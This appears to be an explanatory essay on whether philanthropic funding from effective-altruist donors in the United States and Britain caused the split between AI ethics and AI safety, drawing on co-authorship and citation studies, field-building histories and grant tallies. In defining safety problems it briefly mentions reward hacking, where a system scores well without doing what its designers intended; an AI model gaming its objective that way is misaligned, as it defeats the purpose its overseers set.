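# Did philanthropic funding in the United States and Britain cause the split between AI ethics and AI safety?

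## The split between AI ethics and AI safety, and the funding explanation

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to belong to one of two communities. AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability and transparency, and on the harms that AI systems already cause. AI safety is research and advocacy on keeping advanced AI systems under control and preventing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Each community has its own venues, funders and priorities. Writers call this separation a split, a divide or a schism.

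The disagreement reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024) that some of the criticism came from other researchers who work on the dangers of AI, who objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harm the industry was already causing.

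According to the funding explanation, AI ethics and AI safety split because donors from Silicon Valley and the effective altruism (EA) movement, most of them in the United States and Britain, paid for a separate safety field, while governments in other countries funded research that kept the two sets of concerns together. EA, which was founded largely in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Assessing the funding explanation requires some idea of how separate the fields are, which is harder to determine than one would expect from their public quarrel.

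### What the two fields do

AI ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use. They ask who gets hurt when an employer or a police force relies on an algorithm, who answers for the damage, and whether the people affected can find out what happened. Their methods include audits of deployed systems, mathematical definitions of fairness, and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to shape it. In a well-known audit, "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. They published it at the conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now called FAccT), which is one of the field's two main venues, along with the conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES).

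AI safety researchers mostly start from systems more capable than the ones in use, and ask how people could keep control of an AI system that plans and acts by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the worry that people could lose control, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned it into engineering problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor.

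In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called debate, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?*. One AI system gives an answer and defends it over several rounds against a second system, often a copy of the first, while a person watches. Even if the person cannot check the answer directly, the hope is that they can tell which system won the argument and use that verdict for training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its newest work circulates as preprints and blog posts.

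The boundary between the fields is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a broad meaning of "AI safety", which covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, from a narrow one, which covers only research on catastrophic harm from future systems. On the broad meaning, much of the research on bias and privacy is safety research. They argue that the broad definition is better, and that safety researchers would mostly agree with it if asked but often act on the narrow one. The choice of definition matters because it affects who works with whom, who can apply for which grant, and which experts governments listen to.

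The terms have also changed meaning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) used "ethical AI" for the study of ways to avoid harm to humans, and named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the most important source of funding and research on the general problem. Almost everyone would now call MIRI a safety organisation.

Some people reject the idea of a split. The linguist Emily Bender, in a post that OODA Loop republished, called the "schism" framing ahistorical. If ethics and safety were never one field, donors can't have split them, though they could still have kept them apart. Bristow and colleagues object that the two camps are stereotypes, because many people hold views that fit neither, and both groups want stronger regulation and distrust the companies. They do think the groups differ in how likely they consider it that AI systems will escape human control. Someone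 who thinks the chance is close to zero will disagree with someone who expects it about urgency, spending and regulation, even if they share every value.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation from co-authorship records. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, mostly general conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and the remaining 609 as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, based on the author's papers.

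Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same field, which came to 83.1%. If two fields of roughly equal size collaborated at random, the share would be about half. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

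The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but counts against each field separately. All three percentages would result if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors, and 17 joined one of each.

But this leaves no room for mixed authors, who by the same paper's count make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51.0%. Roytburg and Miller must either have left them out of the calculation or have assigned each of them to a side, and they do not explain which. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure covers only collaboration among people whose papers never cross between the two fields, which makes it much less surprising.

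The 83.1% may well exaggerate how separate the two fields are, but the 51% surely exaggerates how much authors work across them. An author gets the mixed label if a single paper matches a single term from the other field's list, and the lists contain similar terms. For example, "explainability" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term. Authors with many papers will therefore get the label almost by accident.

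Their other tests suggest a more modest divide. Within five steps through the network (a co-author of a co-author, and so on), 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author connect, against the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if they shuffled the labels at random. The gap is real, but pairs of ethics authors connect only 15.0% of the time, so an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in ethics. Pairs of safety authors connect 23.6% of the time. These numbers fit a close-knit safety community next to a scattered ethics one at least as well as two closed camps. At seven steps, the gap between the fields shrinks to one percentage point and loses statistical significance.

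Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields: the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When the ethics and safety labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few authors comes from the structure of the co-authorship network as a whole rather than from the split between ethics and safety.

### Who discusses whom

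Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether authors in one field take up the other field's arguments. Their ethics sample was all 1,775 papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018. Their safety sample was 1,780 papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the publications and preprints of 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. This covers the safety literature much better than conference proceedings alone would.

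They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. One score was for how directly its authors engage with the other field, the other for how far they combine the concerns of both. High and low scores on the two scales yield four categories, and the result is lopsided. Of the 3,536 papers with a full text, 95.4% fell into "disengagement". Only 163 remained:

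- 72 in "compartmentalized coexistence", where authors set the two agendas side by side without working through their differences
- 59 in "critical bridging", where authors face the disagreements and look for shared problems
- 32 in "radical confrontation", where authors try to discredit the other side

Open hostility is rare in the research literature, despite how the two camps talk about each other in the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 attacks, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety. Hostility may well be common on social media and forums, which they did not study.

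The 95.4% is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but their scoring does not distinguish such a refusal from simply not mentioning the other field. Someone who writes about error rates in credit scoring has no particular reason to mention loss of control over advanced AI. The category also includes papers that refer to the other field only in passing, which make up 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers. Nobody has run the same test on two neighbouring fields that are on good terms, so there is no baseline for comparison. The scoring is moderately reliable. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was weak at first (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but it rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some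 of their judgements.

AI ethics and AI safety research overlap more in their subjects than in their citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on how to explain what a model does, faulty benchmarks, weak governance, and how to get human values into AI systems. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, funding is an obvious possible cause.

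Neither study can confirm the suspicion, because neither team recorded which country authors worked in or who funded them. Roytburg and Miller write in their conclusion that separate "funding streams" help to sustain the divide, but they have no data on funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main drivers of open confrontation, but they put these outside the scope of their paper. They list as an open question whether philanthropic, industrial and state money have different effects. The two studies show a split of uncertain depth, but not where it lies or who paid for it. Someone could probably find out from the affiliations and acknowledgements in the papers the two teams analysed.

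### The funding explanation as four claims

A complaint about money came before any theory about it. Bristow and colleagues report that many in AI ethics think spending on extinction risk takes funds and attention away from present harms, and that some on the safety side deny that there is any such imbalance. That argument is about who gets how much. The funding explanation is a claim about causes, and it has four parts:

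1. Private money for AI safety comes mostly from donors in the United States and Britain, and goes mostly to organisations there.
2. This money built separate institutions, with their own jobs, fellowships and forums, so that safety researchers had little need of the ethics field.
3. Public money in other countries did not separate the fields, because governments there funded both under a single label such as "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI.
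4. The split is therefore weaker in those countries.

Writers usually defend one or two of these. *Closing the Gap*, a commentary on Roytburg and Miller by the newsletter author bradleclerc, argues for two, concentrated money and separate institutions. He credits EA with the moral framework and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety) with turning it into a steady supply of grants. He lists the organisations that resulted, "Mostly Bay Area and London", and says that two people's money paid for almost all of it. The list weakens that last claim because it includes the internal safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which pay their own staff.

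According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis on the forum LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to pay for safety research. The claim that funding was concentrated is therefore strongest for the years before then, which are also the years that matter for whether donors caused the split.

The claim about public money tends to come from different people, who are often not thinking about the ethics–safety split. In 2019 Times Higher Education's *New research alliance cements global split on AI ethics* reported on cooperation between Germany, France and Japan, and the split in its headline was between countries. Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden, contrasted the three governments' worries about AI with state control in China and the dominance of private companies in the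 United States. This supports the idea that public funders outside the English-speaking world had their own approach, but it does not show that fairness researchers and safety researchers worked together as a result. A label such as "trustworthy AI" may also have little effect on where the money goes. For *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, the European AI & Society Fund commissioned researchers to find out whether European Union funding serves the Union's promise of trustworthy AI, which suggests that the Fund did not take the answer for granted.

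The remaining claim is that the split is weaker outside the United States and Britain. Neither bibliometric study tests it, and people who hold it seem to infer it from the other three claims, so it is partly an assumption. There is some evidence against it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the position of a European rights group that works on present and near-term effects of AI. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it rejects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) as the sole focus. It also finds gaps and weaknesses in both effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Someone in Berkeley or London could have written much the same thing. This is only one organisation, and it may be reacting to an argument from abroad, but it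 evidently saw a divide and thought it worth saying which side it was on.

"Weaker" can also mean two things. A country's split may be weak because ethics and safety researchers share projects and grants, or because it has hardly any safety researchers for the ethics researchers to be split from. Only the first would show that public money kept the fields together, since a lack of safety researchers would show at most that no one had funded them.

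## The case that effective-altruist money built a separate safety field

According to the strong version of the funding explanation, donors separated AI safety from AI ethics by paying for research and also for a route into safety work, from career advice to a first job, that did not require passing through AI ethics. Research funding alone can enlarge a topic without dividing researchers. If a foundation pays for more research on malaria vaccines, for example, the same departments hire more people, who publish in the same journals and argue with the same colleagues as before.

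People in the movement openly call this field-building. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, defines it as work aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community".

### Why the donors built their own institutions

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the history of AI safety funding. A small group of private donors supported the field in its early years, when most of its ideas came from MIRI and from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's centre at Oxford. The field changed in 2015 and 2016. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and influence passed from the circle around MIRI to people closer to EA, who thought the technical problems more tractable and wanted to work alongside the AI companies. Among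 these people, Campos and Schiff name the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who started an AI risk programme at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy funded fellowships, internships, conferences, academic and independent researchers, and both new organisations and established ones such as MIRI. Campos and Schiff consider the importance of this funding hard to overstate, because one foundation could promote its own strategic views through all of those channels.

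They also explain why so much of the money went to people without academic credentials. Donors entered the field before universities did, so there was no degree in AI risk and no department to provide references, and funders had to rely on their own judgement of individuals. They also had to fund what a university would normally have supplied: online courses, some of whose students lacked the usual prerequisites; platforms for sharing research without formal peer review; and non-profits led by people from unusual academic backgrounds to train new researchers.

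Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, report that Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011, partly because few of the people best placed to judge its mission endorsed it. Open Philanthropy reversed that view in 2015. By then Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He was right that hardly anyone in a university was working on the question, though an ethics researcher might object that he had framed it so that only those people could qualify.

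Effective altruists also care about what would have happened without them. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, a grant to Alice achieves little, because one of them would probably have found her results anyway. Donors who think like this will avoid any subject that already has funders, which gives them a reason to stay out of AI ethics even if they think it worthwhile.

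### Ahmed and colleagues on the resulting community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the AI safety community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They began in 2022, and Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes their study as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of how a group behaves.

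Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four areas: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. According to an abstract posted by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, for a talk by Ahmed, people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", by which the researchers mean a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its community-building and its research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is close makes a career in safety look urgent, and people who take up that career write the papers and posts that later forecasters read. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a lasting voice in public debate.

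This is good evidence that safety became a community with its own culture. It is weaker evidence of a split from ethics, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in depth. Many fields have insider forums and favourite books, and without a comparison it is hard to know how unusual this one is. Starting from a list of grants also made the study likely to find donor money throughout the field. The community carried on after FTX went bankrupt in late 2022 and its fund closed, so whatever the donors had built by then did not depend on any one of them, although Open Philanthropy was still paying for the work.

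Ahmed, who once held a position at the AI Now Institute, an ethics centre, doesn't accept the two-camp picture herself. She told Overthink that treating ethics and safety as opposites had never made sense to her, because many people who work on the social and labour effects of AI don't call their work AI ethics. She also found most of the people she interviewed very earnest.

### From undergraduate to researcher

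The route often begins with career advice. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation, publishes career guides and a job board, and Open Philanthropy's late-2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to it in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Advisers at 80,000 Hours judge problems by importance, tractability (how much extra effort would help) and neglectedness. Ahmed sums up their earlier message as "Everybody's working on ethics, but nobody's working on safety from existential risk". So a student may first hear of AI ethics as a crowded field to avoid. If the funding explanation is right, donors' preferences probably did the most to separate people at this stage, because the advice uses a rule for allocating grants to steer newcomers away from AI ethics.

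Student groups reach people at about the same time. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student journalist's 2026 feature in 34th Street Magazine on why student effective altruists are so determined to save humanity from AI, describes the first general meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club, including its talk of career plans. Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethical consequences of AI, joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That student could just as easily have ended up in AI ethics, but the club reached them first and had a reading list.

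Courses are also part of the case. A university department has to approve a new course, and a philosopher or sociologist there may ask why their subject is missing. Nobody outside the field has to approve an online course on AI risk, so its organisers can leave ethics out without having to defend the decision.

Fellowships train new safety researchers as a doctoral supervisor would. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and relies on what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls a tight circle of EA-aligned donors. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. A fellow's first project, co-authors and references can all come from within the safety field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians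 who want to enter the field, recommends MATS, a similar programme called SPAR, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment and a series of alignment workshops, but not FAccT or AIES.

The field's blog posts appear mainly on two web forums, LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer notes that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Journals and conferences have strangers review papers, and some of them may come from a neighbouring field and complain that the author has ignored it. On a forum, the critics are mostly people who already share the author's assumptions. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual venues: "All the people I want to talk to are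 already working with me," they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

Prizes reward a piece of work, whatever the entrant's CV. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson announced one on LessWrong for the Future of Life Foundation, with about $200,000 set aside for the best ways of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge. An ethics researcher could enter, but they would have to hear about it, and the sponsor sets the question. Prizes seem to me the least important part of the route.

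New non-profits give people already in the field somewhere to work next. METR, which tests what the most capable AI models can do, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to Transformer, it has hired from frontier labs and from EA-linked organisations, including Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Small organisations that need to hire quickly also prefer people they know. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger needs vetting and that someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Researchers who meet at the same fellowships and conferences have that advantage, which ethics researchers mostly lack.

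The last part of the case concerns jobs in the labs and in government. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded his non-profit, and then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The separation is harder to maintain in government, though. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that President Biden's executive order on AI used "safety" for everything from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity. Wang calls the word a "boundary object", a term that lets groups cooperate while each understands it in its own way. Ethics and safety people who work on the same policy have to deal with each other, even if they disagree about what they are making safe.

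Donors did not pay for the whole route into AI safety. Ahmed says a lot of voluntary labour goes into the community, and the labs pay their own staff. Philanthropy matters most in the middle, where it funds the fellowships and non-profits that support people between university and a job. Researchers on this route are free to read ethics papers, but nobody requires them to.

The route also separates safety researchers from researchers who don't work on ethics. Transformer reports that some researchers in natural language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The natural language processing researchers say the newcomers ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods. This suggests that the donors' institutions drew people away from academic research in general, including AI ethics.

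### Gebru's criticism and the funder's aims

Timnit Gebru argues in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that EA's ideology now drives the research agenda of AI as a whole, and that it has set off a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She describes EA as an overwhelmingly white and male movement whose influence has reached alarming levels. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. TIME reports that she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

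Roytburg and Miller also think EA has heavily influenced the direction of safety research, but Gebru's claim goes well beyond that. If she is right, the safety field is not an enclave, since its ideas steer the biggest companies in the industry. Both views could be true if safety researchers are distant from ethics researchers but close to the labs, as Campos and Schiff believe. They think the field has "largely failed to form coalitions" with AI ethics, its more natural ally, while keeping unusually strong ties with the companies. They add that those ties may make its funders reluctant to pay for work the companies would find hostile.

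People inside the safety field argue about this too. Some think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up the AI race. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money a little later or from someone else, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Neither side can test what would have happened without the grant.

Open Philanthropy describes its aims quite differently from Gebru. In its 2020 post on AI governance grants, it says it wants to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is willing to fund people who have no interest in that subject if their work would help. It thinks few others share its focus, which it finds understandable because the issues are speculative and lie beyond most organisations' planning horizon.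 It also wants to build assets for the field, such as the institutions, professional networks and "credentialing methods" listed in a footnote, which is very close to what it is accused of in the funding explanation.

The post lists 37 grants, including awards to Stanford, Yale, MIT, Georgetown, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the World Economic Forum, so Open Philanthropy did look well beyond its own movement. Four grants went to the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and none to AI Now. Open Philanthropy seems to have found more outside partners on governance among security experts than among people who study discrimination. The list stops in 2020 and leaves out most of the technical grants, so it is not conclusive evidence.

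### Neglect by universities and public funders

A separate field could also have formed because academics and government funders mostly rejected alignment research. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would lose funding and could not support as many students. On this account, any donor who cared about alignment would have had to build institutions for it, whatever the donor's philosophy.

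The neglect explanation is hard to separate from the funding explanation, because EA donors look for causes that others neglect. Both predict the same early grants, but they have different implications for the form the institutions took. AI ethics was also a young field in the 2010s, and its researchers set up peer-reviewed conferences. Safety researchers could have done the same, but they mostly relied on forums and fellowships, which suited people who lacked credentials and thought there was little time.

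They also differ on what happened once the neglect ended. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Ahmed says philanthropists have helped create pools of money of around $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of computer science. If neglect were the only cause, safety research should be moving back into universities. Some of it is, but applications to MATS have risen sharply over the same years, and Krueger's researchers had reasons unrelated to rejection for staying out of academic venues.

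Some of those reasons have nothing to do with donors either. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says academic computer science isn't set up to support the cost of training frontier models.

Campos and Schiff trace the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety to a disagreement over which harms matter most, rather than to money, though they say competition for funding and attention then hardened it. Some of the resentment was personal. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, prominent ethics researchers criticised him for not having reacted in the same way when Gebru was forced out. Not everyone divided the field into two camps, however. *Activism by the AI Community*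 (2020) lists Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, alongside AI Now as achievements of a single AI community, although this doesn't mean that the two centres worked together.

The hardest thing to establish is what the researchers would have done without the money. Donors split the fields only if many of the people they funded would otherwise have worked alongside ethics researchers. Ahmed's imaginary undergraduate, who starts out worried about the ethics of technology, might well have done so. The professor who feared for his funding would have carried on with ordinary computer science, and many of the physicists and mathematicians whom Ahmed found in the field might never have worked on the dangers of AI. Without people like them, the safety field would probably have been much smaller, but still separate.

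## How concentrated safety funding is in the United States and Britain

The first of the funding explanation's four claims is that private money for AI safety mostly comes from the United States and Britain and stays there. This should be the easiest of the four to check, because the largest funders publish their grants. But the totals depend heavily on what counts as AI safety, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown by country.

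### How much philanthropists spend

Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong post updated in January 2025, gives a similar total of about $336 million, or 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given away. Both figures come from the foundation's own records, so they don't independently confirm each other.

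Two smaller funds have also supported the field for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, often to individuals. The figures below cover only AI safety.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $63.6 million | about $400 million |
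| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $13.2 million | about $35 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | $4 million | about $3 million |

The first two columns come from the LessWrong post. The third is a rougher tally of what the funders have published or announced, and it uses a broader definition of AI safety. Coefficient's figure is the total of the 226 grants it lists for 2025 in two of its funds. The LTFF has not reported its payouts for a long time, so its figure is little more than a guess.

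Coefficient's giving to AI safety probably did not grow sixfold in a year. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. That implies growth of roughly $350 million across all causes, including global health and animal welfare, and by the table's figures AI safety alone would account for nearly all of it. More likely, the 2024 figure leaves out many grants that the 2025 figure includes, perhaps for policy work and training.

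Coefficient's estimate for 2024 also suggests that the LessWrong count is narrow. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That puts AI safety and security funding at roughly $450 million to $750 million. The LessWrong post lists $111.2 million for 2024, between a seventh and a quarter of that.

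Some of the concentration in the post's figures also comes from what it counts. It defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs, and concentrates on EA funds and the leading labs. If a German foundation paid for research on making ordinary machine learning more robust, its money would not appear. The post does mention an estimate that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruists do, if the estimate includes a heavily discounted share of university work on transparency, robustness and similar topics. Universities in many countries do that kind of work, so including it would lower the American share.

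### Coefficient's share

Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million was 57% of the $111.2 million that the LessWrong post counts for 2024. But that total includes some money that isn't philanthropy in the usual sense: $10 million from the National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from a grant programme run by OpenAI, and $3 million from a fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Without these, the total is $88.3 million and Open Philanthropy's share rises to 72%.

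The 2025 figures for the other funders are rough. Longview Philanthropy, a British organisation that advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave around $10 million each, and Manifund, a platform for quick grants, gave $6 million. With the SFF and the LTFF, the total for everyone except Coefficient is $154 million, which makes Coefficient's $400 million 72% of the $554 million total. The shares for the two years are similar partly by luck, because the definitions differ, and some of the 2025 money may be counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient calls itself and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, but does not give a percentage.

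Coefficient also gives money to other funders, which pass it on. It supplied about 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022 and $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for safety research in 2023 and 2024. It gave $12 million to FAR.AI, which, according to *Grantmaking*, uses the money to support academics and independent researchers nominated by experts.

However, Coefficient no longer spends only its founders' fortune. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna said it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. That is about a fifth of its giving across all causes, and she does not say how much went to AI. The claim that two people's money pays for almost the whole safety field was probably truer five years ago than it is now.

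### Donors, recipients and places of work

A donor, a recipient and the researchers who do the work can be in three different countries, and people who say the money is "in" the United States and Britain rarely specify whose location they mean.

Safety funding is a little less concentrated in the United States and Britain than the funding explanation implies. Tallinn's fund and Macroscopic together gave about $65 million of the $554 million in 2025, or 12%. American and British donors therefore supplied at most 88%, and less if some of Longview's clients live elsewhere.

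However, most of Tallinn's money goes to organisations far from where he lives. The LessWrong post names five that the SFF funded in 2023. ARC Evals (which became METR), FAR.AI, Ought and Redwood Research were American, and the Centre for the Governance of AI was British. This counts against the idea that the field is located where it is because its donors live there. Tallinn funded largely the same organisations as Moskovitz and Tuna, presumably because they were doing the work he cared about.

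A recipient's legal home can also be misleading about where its work takes place. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to people who will work there in person. A tally by recipients' legal homes would count money the institute spent on a researcher in Berlin as American. It would also record the $12 million that went to FAR.AI as one American grant, whoever did the research. (That would be correct for one of the projects the grant pays for, on explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs, which is at Berkeley.) BlueDot Impact, a British charity, has enrolled more than 4,500 students and professionals in its online courses, many of whom may be outside Britain.

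### A small count by country

Nobody seems to have published a full count by country. Making one would mean finding the country of each recipient of Coefficient's 226 listed grants from 2025 and adding up the grants and dollars for each country, which might take a few days. The best available substitute is a list of the organisations that funders and observers name as examples.

Coefficient's appeal for more funders names nine organizations, counting Percy Liang's group at Stanford as one. It doesn't give their countries, but eight are based in the United States: Stanford, Epoch AI, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Redwood Research, Theorem, the Center for a New American Security, RAND and MATS. The ninth, BlueDot Impact, is in Britain. The LessWrong post adds three more that Open Philanthropy has funded, all American: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for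 AI Safety and MIRI. Its list of SFF grantees includes Redwood, which is already counted, and four others, three of them American.

| | Organisations named | United States | Britain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's appeal | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Other Open Philanthropy grantees | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other SFF grantees | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 14 (87.5%) | 2 (12.5%) | 0 |

This sample has faults. Coefficient chose its examples to impress potential donors, many of them American, and the LessWrong post picked well-known names. The count gives large and small institutes equal weight. It omits individuals, who receive many of the LTFF's grants (the median grant is $25,000) and could live almost anywhere.

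Even if the 16 grantees were a random sample, finding none outside the United States and Britain would not rule out a fair amount of funding elsewhere. If a share *p* of all grantees were outside the two countries, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − *p*)^16, which falls below 5% only when *p* is more than about 17%. The sample is therefore consistent with concentrated funding, but also with one grantee in ten being elsewhere.

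A count in dollars could look quite different from a count of grants. Open Philanthropy's median safety grant was about $257,000 but its average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants make up much of the total. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports one of these, a $36 million grant from Coefficient to Redwood in November 2025. That is slightly more than the SFF gave to all its AI safety grantees that year. If the biggest recipients are as likely to be American as the well-known ones, funding will be more concentrated by dollars than by number of grants.

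Britain is a distant second in this count, so the claim about philanthropic funding is mostly about the United States. Much of Britain's weight in the field comes from public money. In 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That is more than the LessWrong post's total for all philanthropic safety funding in 2024, though the government may have meant to spend it over more than one year.

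### The new money of 2026

Observer reports that Coefficient has committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. It is Coefficient's largest grant for technical safety so far. The full amount would be nearly half of what Open Philanthropy had given the entire field by 2023, and 8% of the about $2 billion that Coefficient is on track to give to all causes in 2026.

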